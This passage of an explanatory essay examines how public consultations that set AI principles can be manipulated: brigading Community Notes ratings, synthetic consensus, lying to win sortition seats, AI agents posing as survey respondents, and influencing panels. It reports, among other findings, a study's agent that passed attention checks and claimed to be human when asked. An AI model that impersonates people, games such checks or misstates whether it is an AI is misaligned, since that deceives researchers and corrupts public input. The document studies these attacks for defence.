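In another version, hostile raters voted down only helpful notes with one slant, as a party's supporters might do to keep corrections off their side's posts. When they made up about 20 per cent of raters, the system suppressed every note they targeted and treated other notes as before. They needed fewer people when honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by their slant. In the worst combination, hostile raters could suppress nine-tenths of the targeted notes while making up only 5 per cent of raters.

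X's model includes a filter meant to stop hostile raters. It discards a rater's ratings if fewer than two-thirds of them match the system's final verdicts. When hostile raters made up well under 12 per cent of the total, the filter caught most of those who misbehaved consistently. Beyond that point, they changed the verdicts that the filter relies on. When a good note fails, the filter treats the hostile raters who marked it down as accurate and the honest raters who supported it as wrong. In the targeted attack, most of the raters it removed were honest, and switching it off made little difference to the errors. Like the filters for BlenderBot's trolls, it can mistake disagreement with the majority for bad faith.

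By June 2025, 1.15 million people had rated notes on X. Twelve per cent of them would be about 138,000 people, far more than most campaigns could recruit, but 12 per cent of the raters on a note with 92 ratings is only 11 people. The simulation scattered hostile raters at random. It did not test a small group gathering on one note, which is how a real campaign would probably work.

The simulation also gives attackers an unrealistic advantage, since they always recognise a helpful note. Even with only honest raters, the system failed to publish at least 30 per cent of the helpful notes. In a smaller test, where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the figure was just over 1 per cent. The smaller test differed in other ways too, but a shortage of ratings is probably much of the problem, as it is in consultations.

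Truong and colleagues modelled each person's viewpoint as a single number because X does. Real people also differ by race, age, religion and much else, so the researchers regard their simulation as the easiest test the system could face. But the live system has safeguards beyond the core model and its filter, and the study doesn't show how those would have changed the results.

### Tests on real ratings, and X's repairs

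*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Stanford and X, uses X's real ratings to study infiltration. A few accounts build up rating histories that make them look like people with opposed viewpoints, then all support the same note. The team calls the result synthetic consensus. They worked offline, without manipulating notes on the live site. Four of them work on Community Notes, so they have an interest in how it looks, but they also know its defences better than outsiders do.

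They calculated how many recent notes could be lifted above the helpfulness threshold by fewer than ten such ratings. The ranges depend on how extreme the accounts' apparent viewpoints can be.

| Notes with helpfulness below | Share that could pass |
|---|---|
| −0.05 (already rated not helpful) | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5–1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0–10.7% |
| 0.40 (everything under the threshold) | 27.2–31.6% |

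The attack works mainly on borderline notes and hardly at all on bad ones. Selvam and colleagues estimate that attacking one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for ten phone-verified accounts. AI agents could reduce the work of maintaining the accounts' histories, but *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (University of British Columbia, January 2026) still described full-scale swarms of such agents as theoretical.

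The calculation also showed that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's helpfulness score, which a rater who understood the model could exploit to promote a note. With the raters' numbers held fixed, the model in effect fits a straight line to the ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints, and takes the line's height at the neutral point as the note's helpfulness score. Suppose everyone so far has a viewpoint near −0.5 and likes the note. If somebody at −1 then dislikes it, the line slopes up more steeply towards the neutral point, and the score rises.

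X has several further checks that make attacks harder. It looks for accounts that often rate the same notes in the same way, and either drops their ratings or recalculates the scores without them. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. These checks matter most when attackers reuse accounts, which they would want to do so that they need fewer of them. Another check requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, but infiltrators meet it easily because they have already placed accounts on both sides.

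The newest repair relies on the fact that attackers choose which notes to rate. X asks some contributors for ratings, through notifications or a feed of notes that need attention. It now recalculates each note's score from those requested ratings alone, and withholds the note if the new score differs too much from the original. If X requested ratings from a random 1 per cent of contributors, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts to get the same number into the sample, raising the cost from $30 to about $3,000. That might still be cheap for a government or a large company. Selvam and colleagues report that X has deployed the repair, but give no measurements of how well it works there.

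As they describe it, the repair can block a bad note that attackers have pushed up, but it would not publish a good note that they had pushed down, which is the attack Truong's team studied. A consultation could do better by triggering a review whenever the requested and open votes differed widely, whichever was higher.

Figures from the live site don't show how often anyone manipulates it. In January 2025, X was showing 7.9 per cent of all notes written, and 88.1 per cent were still waiting for more ratings. Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74 per cent of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them. Hostile raters could produce these numbers, but so could honest disagreement or a shortage of raters. On X, later ratings can also undo an attack, because a note that becomes public attracts new raters and may then stop being shown. After a developer trains a model on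 a principle, people can't vote on it again unless the developer arranges another vote.

### Does bridging favour the inoffensive?

Even if nobody manipulates it, a bridging rule may select statements because they are vague. "The AI should be kind" might win 95 per cent support in both groups and score 0.90. Now suppose 95 per cent of the 600 people in one group and 10 per cent of the 400 in the other agree that an AI system should describe same-sex marriages in the same terms as any other marriage. Majority rule would adopt that statement, with 61 per cent support overall, but its bridging score would be below 0.10.

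Small and colleagues reply that multiplying across groups protects minorities, because a majority can't outvote them. This is true when a proposed principle targets a minority. If 90 per cent of a group of 900 want an AI to treat a religion as suspect and all 100 of its followers object, majority rule adopts the principle and bridging gives it a score of zero. But the same veto lets people who dislike the minority block a principle that the minority needs. Bridging protects people from new harms better than it helps them end old ones, so it favours whatever the model already does.

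The protection also depends on the software identifying the minority as a separate group. Suppose those followers number only 50 and vote like the rest of group A on most subjects. If the other 550 members of A and everyone in B support the hostile principle, it scores 0.92 even though all 50 object. Community Notes could miss them in the same way because it uses a single scale of viewpoints. X could add more dimensions, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the model might then bridge differences in writing style or humour.

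Defenders of bridging can point to cases where it found substantive agreement. In 2015, nearly 2,000 people in Taiwan used Polis to discuss whether Uber should operate there. They split into supporters and opponents of the company, but both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance and wanted fair regulation. Agreement depended partly on wording. Uber's opponents rejected the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve. A poll with fixed questions might have missed this.

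Polis's makers chose the Uber dispute as their example, and it left room for a compromise that gave both sides something. A dispute over whether to treat one group of people as equals may leave no such room. Bridging seems better suited to questions where most people can accept a compromise, such as how blunt an assistant should be, than to questions of basic rights. Those are safer among the limits that no vote can change.

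The choice of formula also affects how bland the winning statements are. Blair and colleagues scored statements from a Polis discussion of Seattle's $15 minimum wage, which had 339 voters. The top statement by pairwise disagreement was a mild one, that something needed to be done about inequality and that the policy was "a good if imperfect start". Averaging the lowest support across divisions produced a blunter winner, that no business should be able to pay less than a livable wage. The top statement by Polis's own score expressed worry about higher prices. All three winners took some position on the issue, but this is only one discussion.

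Blair and colleagues suggest giving platitudes less weight when working out who disagrees with whom. A person or a language model would judge how substantial each statement is. A platitude could still score well, since nearly everyone would agree with it. Organisers could use the same judgement to drop empty statements from the results, but whoever makes that judgement can then remove a substantial statement by calling it empty.

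Another defence is that a process can look for agreement and still show where groups disagree. The definition quoted in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* includes "creating space for productive conflict" among the aims of bridging. Polis's reports list the statements that distinguish each group as well as those the groups agree on, so a developer could publish both and explain what it would do about a principle that one group strongly wanted and another rejected. A developer that trained its model only on the highest-scoring statements would leave its own staff to settle those disputes.

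## Invited samples instead of open participation

Whether a consultation publishes its disputes or bridges them, the result depends on who took part. An attacker's main advantage in an open process is that anyone can join, and organisers can remove it by hearing only from people they invite. Suppose a campaign has 1,001 committed supporters in a country of a million adults. In an open vote, they could reverse a 55–45 result among 10,000 voters, as in the earlier example. If the organisers instead invite 10,000 adults picked at random, about ten of the supporters will receive an invitation, and the rest cannot take part.

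An open link does not give this protection. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a 2025 survey that its organisers shared on social media and through professional and consumer groups. They expected about 60 responses and received 32 in three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had written most of them.

### Open calls, survey panels and sortition

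| Method | Who can take part | How an attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Open call | Anyone who hears about it | Turns up, or sends other people |
| Quota sample from a survey panel | People who have signed up with a survey company, until each group is full | Joins the panel and waits for the survey |
| Sortition | People the organisers pick by lot | Has to be invited, then accepts |

Anthropic recruited its 2023 participants through a survey company. Such a sample can match the population in age, gender and income, but its members usually chose to join the company's panel, often for the money, and may differ from other people in ways nobody measured.

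Sortition means choosing participants by lot, usually with quotas so that they resemble the population. Governments use it for citizens' assemblies, in which a few dozen to a few hundred people hear evidence, discuss a policy and make recommendations. *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) mentions the Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion, which led to constitutional change. Because most people decline to take part, organisers first invite a large random sample, then draw the members from those who volunteer.

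### Who accepts the invitation

Attackers can regain much of their advantage at the volunteering stage. Suppose 2 per cent of the people invited are attackers, who all accept, while only 3 per cent of the others do. Of 10,000 people invited, 200 attackers and 294 others volunteer, so attackers are about 40 per cent of the volunteers. In general, if a is the attackers' share of those invited and r is the rate at which everyone else accepts, their share of the volunteers is

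a / (a + r × (1 − a))

A panel of 50 drawn at random from these volunteers would include about 20 attackers. In the simulated committee described earlier, 22 attackers were enough on average to pass a harmful proposal, and about a third of random panels would include at least that many.

These attackers don't have to coordinate. They could be sincere members of a movement who care far more about the subject than most people do. But the movement has to be large, because 2 per cent of a million adults is 20,000 people. The campaign with 1,001 supporters would make up only about 3 per cent of the volunteers, even if every invited supporter accepted.

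Organisers can directly reduce the attackers' share of participants by persuading more of the other invited people to accept. If payment and childcare raised these people's acceptance rate from 3 to 6 per cent, the attackers' share would fall from 40 to 25 per cent. At an acceptance rate of 30 per cent, it would fall to about 6 per cent. The incentives would not bring in more attackers, because all the invited attackers were already coming.

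### When quotas help

Demographic quotas don't reduce the attackers' share of seats if the attackers resemble the population in age, gender and region, because they will make up about 40 per cent of the volunteers in every group. Quotas help when attackers are concentrated in one group. If all 200 attackers are over 65, and that age group is a fifth of the population, only 54 other volunteers will be over 65. A quota would give the group 10 of the 50 seats, and attackers would fill about eight of them, compared with about 20 seats without the quota.

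Quotas can also help the attackers. Suppose half the population has no degree, and only 1 per cent of that half accepts an invitation, compared with 5 per cent of graduates. If 10,000 people are invited, and 20 of them are attackers without degrees who all accept, the volunteers will include 250 graduates and about 70 non-graduates, counting the attackers. A plain lottery would give the attackers about 6 per cent of the seats. Reserving half the seats for non-graduates would raise the attackers' share to 14 per cent.

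A quota on opinions would address the problem more directly. If 2 per cent of adults think an AI system should never refuse a request, the organisers could give that view one seat in 50. But they would first need to estimate that share reliably, which takes another survey that people can decline. They would also have to decide which opinions deserve a quota. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) argues that organisers must first find out which characteristics people care about. Its two UK surveys asked respondents which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better, and varied the members' party and concern about climate change as well as their demographics. Organisers of an AI consultation could run a similar test with attitudes to AI.

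But volunteers can lie about their opinions, and nobody can check.

### Lying to get a seat

Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*, showed how much volunteers can gain by misstating their characteristics. In their example, a ten-person panel on climate policy reserves two seats for people who are less concerned about climate change, since they make up 20 per cent of the population. Only four of the 100 volunteers are less concerned, a proportion based on a real assembly. A more concerned volunteer who tells the truth competes with 95 others for eight seats, so her chance of selection is about 8 per cent. If she claims to be less concerned, she competes with four others for two seats, and her chance rises to 40 per cent. If she is chosen, she takes a seat reserved for someone less concerned.

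No selection rule can completely remove the incentive to lie about which group one belongs to. When one group volunteers less often than another, filling its quota means giving its volunteers a better chance of being selected, so other people can gain by pretending to belong to it.

Some rules make the incentive much worse. Leximin, a widely used rule meant to be fair to every volunteer, makes the lowest chance of selection among them as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Suppose exactly half the panel must rent their homes and exactly half must distrust AI companies. Most volunteers are homeowners who distrust the companies. A few are homeowners who trust them or renters who distrust them, and none are renters who trust them. The panel can meet both quotas only if each distrustful homeowner on it is matched by a trusting renter, so the largest group of volunteers has no chance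 of selection. If one of them pretends to be a trusting renter, the others can be selected, but only alongside him. Leximin then selects him every time, because that gives the others their best chance. His lie raises his chance of selection from zero to 100%, and recruiting more volunteers of the same kinds would not change that.

Flanigan and colleagues tested simple forms of lying on data from eight real selections. In one, a volunteer claimed, for each characteristic, whichever value was scarcest among the volunteers. Someone could guess the scarce values without seeing the algorithm, for example by assuming that people with less education rarely volunteer. The leximin algorithm remained highly vulnerable to this strategy even when the researchers made the pool many times larger by duplicating the volunteers.

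### Selection rules that limit the gain

The rule that resists lying best in their analysis keeps the highest chance of selection as low as possible. With k seats and n volunteers, the most that one liar can gain is then of the order of

k / n

so twice as many volunteers roughly halve the possible gain. Flanigan and colleagues prove that no rule of the kind they studied can shrink the gain faster as the pool grows. The bound assumes that the pool contains enough volunteers of the types needed to fill the panel. The rule's drawback is unfairness, because in all eight datasets it left at least one volunteer with no chance of selection.

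Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which avoids both very high and very low chances. Its main version minimises

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

If the average chance of selection is 10 per cent, the highest 20 and the lowest 5, the score is 20/10 + 10/5 = 4, while equal chances for everyone would score 2. A group of c liars can raise one member's chance by at most the order of √c / n, provided that many volunteers share each combination of characteristics found in the pool. That condition is demanding because, as de Azevedo and Gölz note, few volunteers are identical when there are many quotas. On data from real assemblies, though, Goldilocks came close to the best achievable values for both the highest and the lowest chance.

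De Azevedo and Gölz's method gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability. Organisers could in principle do this by drawing names at random, checking the quotas and starting again until a panel met them all. The algorithm gets the same result and was fast enough for 78 of 86 real selection problems. The method resists lying as well as possible under assumptions like those of Flanigan and colleagues, and it makes the panel as hard to predict as the quotas allow. This makes bribery before the draw expensive. If each volunteer has a one in ten chance of a seat, a briber must on average pay ten volunteers for every panel member he gets.

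All these results concern lies about characteristics, so they don't reduce the 40 per cent in the earlier example, where attackers can describe themselves truthfully and still crowd the pool. A larger pool also doesn't help much if the number of liars grows in proportion. Under the rule with the k / n bound, c liars can gain their group on the order of c × k / n seats, which stays the same if c is a fixed share of n.

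The organisers could cheat too, by choosing a panel they like and calling it random. To prevent this, some publish an anonymised list of, say, 1,000 possible panels and draw one in public. A volunteer who appears on 100 of them can see that her chance of being chosen is 10 per cent. But the draw does not show whether the organisers sent the original invitations at random.

### AI respondents in survey panels

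Inviting people from a commercial panel works only if the panel's members are real people. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answered surveys as an invented person and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, the questions that survey companies use to catch careless people and simple bots. When asked to reveal whether it was a language model, it always answered as a human would.

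The agent could also follow an instruction to bias a poll. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), adding between 10 and 52 fake responses would have flipped the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. At five cents per response, 52 responses would have cost $2.60. Those polls must have been very close. Overturning a clear majority would take many more responses.

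Passing a survey's checks is easier than getting into a panel and staying there. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish an agent that completes a survey when given the link from one that keeps an account on a panel for months while the company watches for suspicious patterns. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the first kind of agent. One coauthor works for Prolific, a survey company, and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound.

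The best evidence on how common such agents are comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took a survey in person, then kept the five that best distinguished people from agents. Of the people tested in person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one ranged from 6 per cent at Prolific, not significantly different from the in-person group, to 41 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of the online respondents who failed were probably people pasting in text.

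Other estimates are lower. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that flagged under 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for that study and supplied the detection tool, and Westwood objected that outsiders could not check the tool. Robinson's *The Bots Have Arrived* puts fully autonomous agents at less than 0.1 per cent of traffic at CloudResearch, which also sells survey panels. The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things, but they all suggest the choice of panel matters a great deal.

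Suspect responses can distort the results of the kind of question an AI consultation asks. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to rate how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. Without the responses that failed the tests, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the difference from the in-person group was no longer statistically significant.

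One agent in Zhang and colleagues' study was never caught. An expert had built it with full knowledge of the tests, and it cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues find that cost reassuring because nobody could make money with the agent. But a lobby would be trying to influence the results, not make money from the surveys. If it could get a hundred accounts onto the panel, a hundred such responses would cost $623, about a third of the $2,000 needed to rent a hundred credentials in the earlier example.

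The tests always caught agents designed without knowledge of them, so organisers have good reason to keep their detection methods secret and change them often. This secrecy is an exception to the advice to publish the rules in advance, and it could let organisers discard answers they dislike by claiming a machine wrote them. To guard against this, they could let an independent auditor see the tests and the rejected responses.

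Detectors that look only at the text are becoming less useful. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that such detectors did little better than chance against agents imitating a whole person, though the agents' behaviour across a survey still left traces. Real participants who use a chatbot are a separate problem. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found copying and pasting to be a fairly reliable sign of chatbot use. A consultation of a thousand real people could therefore still collect answers written largely by one or two language models.

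People also cheat without AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in which people swap advice on getting into surveys and buy and sell worker accounts. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who knew little English. Even if they answered sincerely, they would fail the tests of honest identity and entitlement.

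Sortition avoids most of this manipulation because organisers select participants at random instead of letting people sign themselves up. *Public opinion trends in American society* makes the same point about surveys that identify their participants in advance, and adds that fake respondents almost disappear when interviewers meet people face to face. Someone invited by post could still ask a chatbot to answer for them, but nobody could use one invitation to submit many responses.

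### Influence on a sitting panel

The work on selection rules doesn't cover what happens after the draw, when the panel becomes an easier target. If 50 members split 27 to 23, three of the majority can reverse the result by changing sides, whereas 501 voters would have to switch in the open vote of 10,000. A company that stood to gain $1 million from one principle could afford to spend a lot to sway three people.

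The framing of a question affects all the panellists at once. Panellists asked how to stop an AI system from causing harm will probably favour more caution than those asked how to stop it from being too cautious to be useful. Organisers could test for this by giving each version to half the panel, though with 25 people in each half they would detect only a large effect.

Expert witnesses have similar influence. Members of the public rarely know how a model is trained, so they depend on the few people invited to explain it. If one of four witnesses wrongly tells the panel that a safeguard is impossible, all 50 members may believe it and vote accordingly. Such an error would be easier to catch if opposing groups each nominated a witness and the panel could also call its own. However, whoever chooses the opposing groups can influence the result, and a developer may employ most of the people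 who know the answer.

Facilitators run the discussions and often write the summaries. A facilitator who lets a confident member talk for half an hour, or leaves an objection out of the notes, can change a recommendation without lying. Organisers can rotate facilitators between tables and have members approve the summaries, which takes time but needs no special skill.

Lobbyists can approach panel members as soon as they know the members' names. Keeping the names secret until the panel reports makes this harder, but it also stops journalists from discovering that a member works for the sponsor. An outside auditor could check for conflicts of interest while the names stay secret. Organisers who want the panel to hear from legitimate lobbies could require those lobbies to write publicly to all the members, and require members to report any private approach.

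### The case against closed processes

Inviting a sample leaves most of the people affected without a voice, even if everyone has an equal chance of being picked. In a country of a million adults, each has on average a 1 in 20,000 chance of a seat on a panel of 50. Leaving people out matters less if the organisers mainly want the public's wisdom, because a good sample may judge as well as the whole population.

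Small minorities are likely to be missing from an invited panel. If a group is 0.5 per cent of the population, a panel of 50 that mirrors the population has only about a 22 per cent chance of including a member of that group. Organisers can reserve seats for the minorities they think of, but an open process also lets groups they have overlooked come forward and point out the omission.

Inviting a sample also gives the sponsor more power. The sponsor usually controls the agenda already, and now it also decides whom to invite, which quotas to set and which witnesses to call. An open call at least lets in people the sponsor would rather not hear. Replacing it with invitations shuts out critics along with brigades, and a sponsor that fears criticism can present the change as a security measure.

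Organisers can keep part of the process open by letting anyone submit statements and evidence while only an invited sample votes. A brigade could still flood the list of statements and make more work for the moderators, but its members could not vote unless they were invited. Organisers could also let everyone vote and publish the open result beside the sample's. If a principle did much better in the open vote, the organisers could ask its supporters for their reasons and present those reasons to the sample before it voted again.
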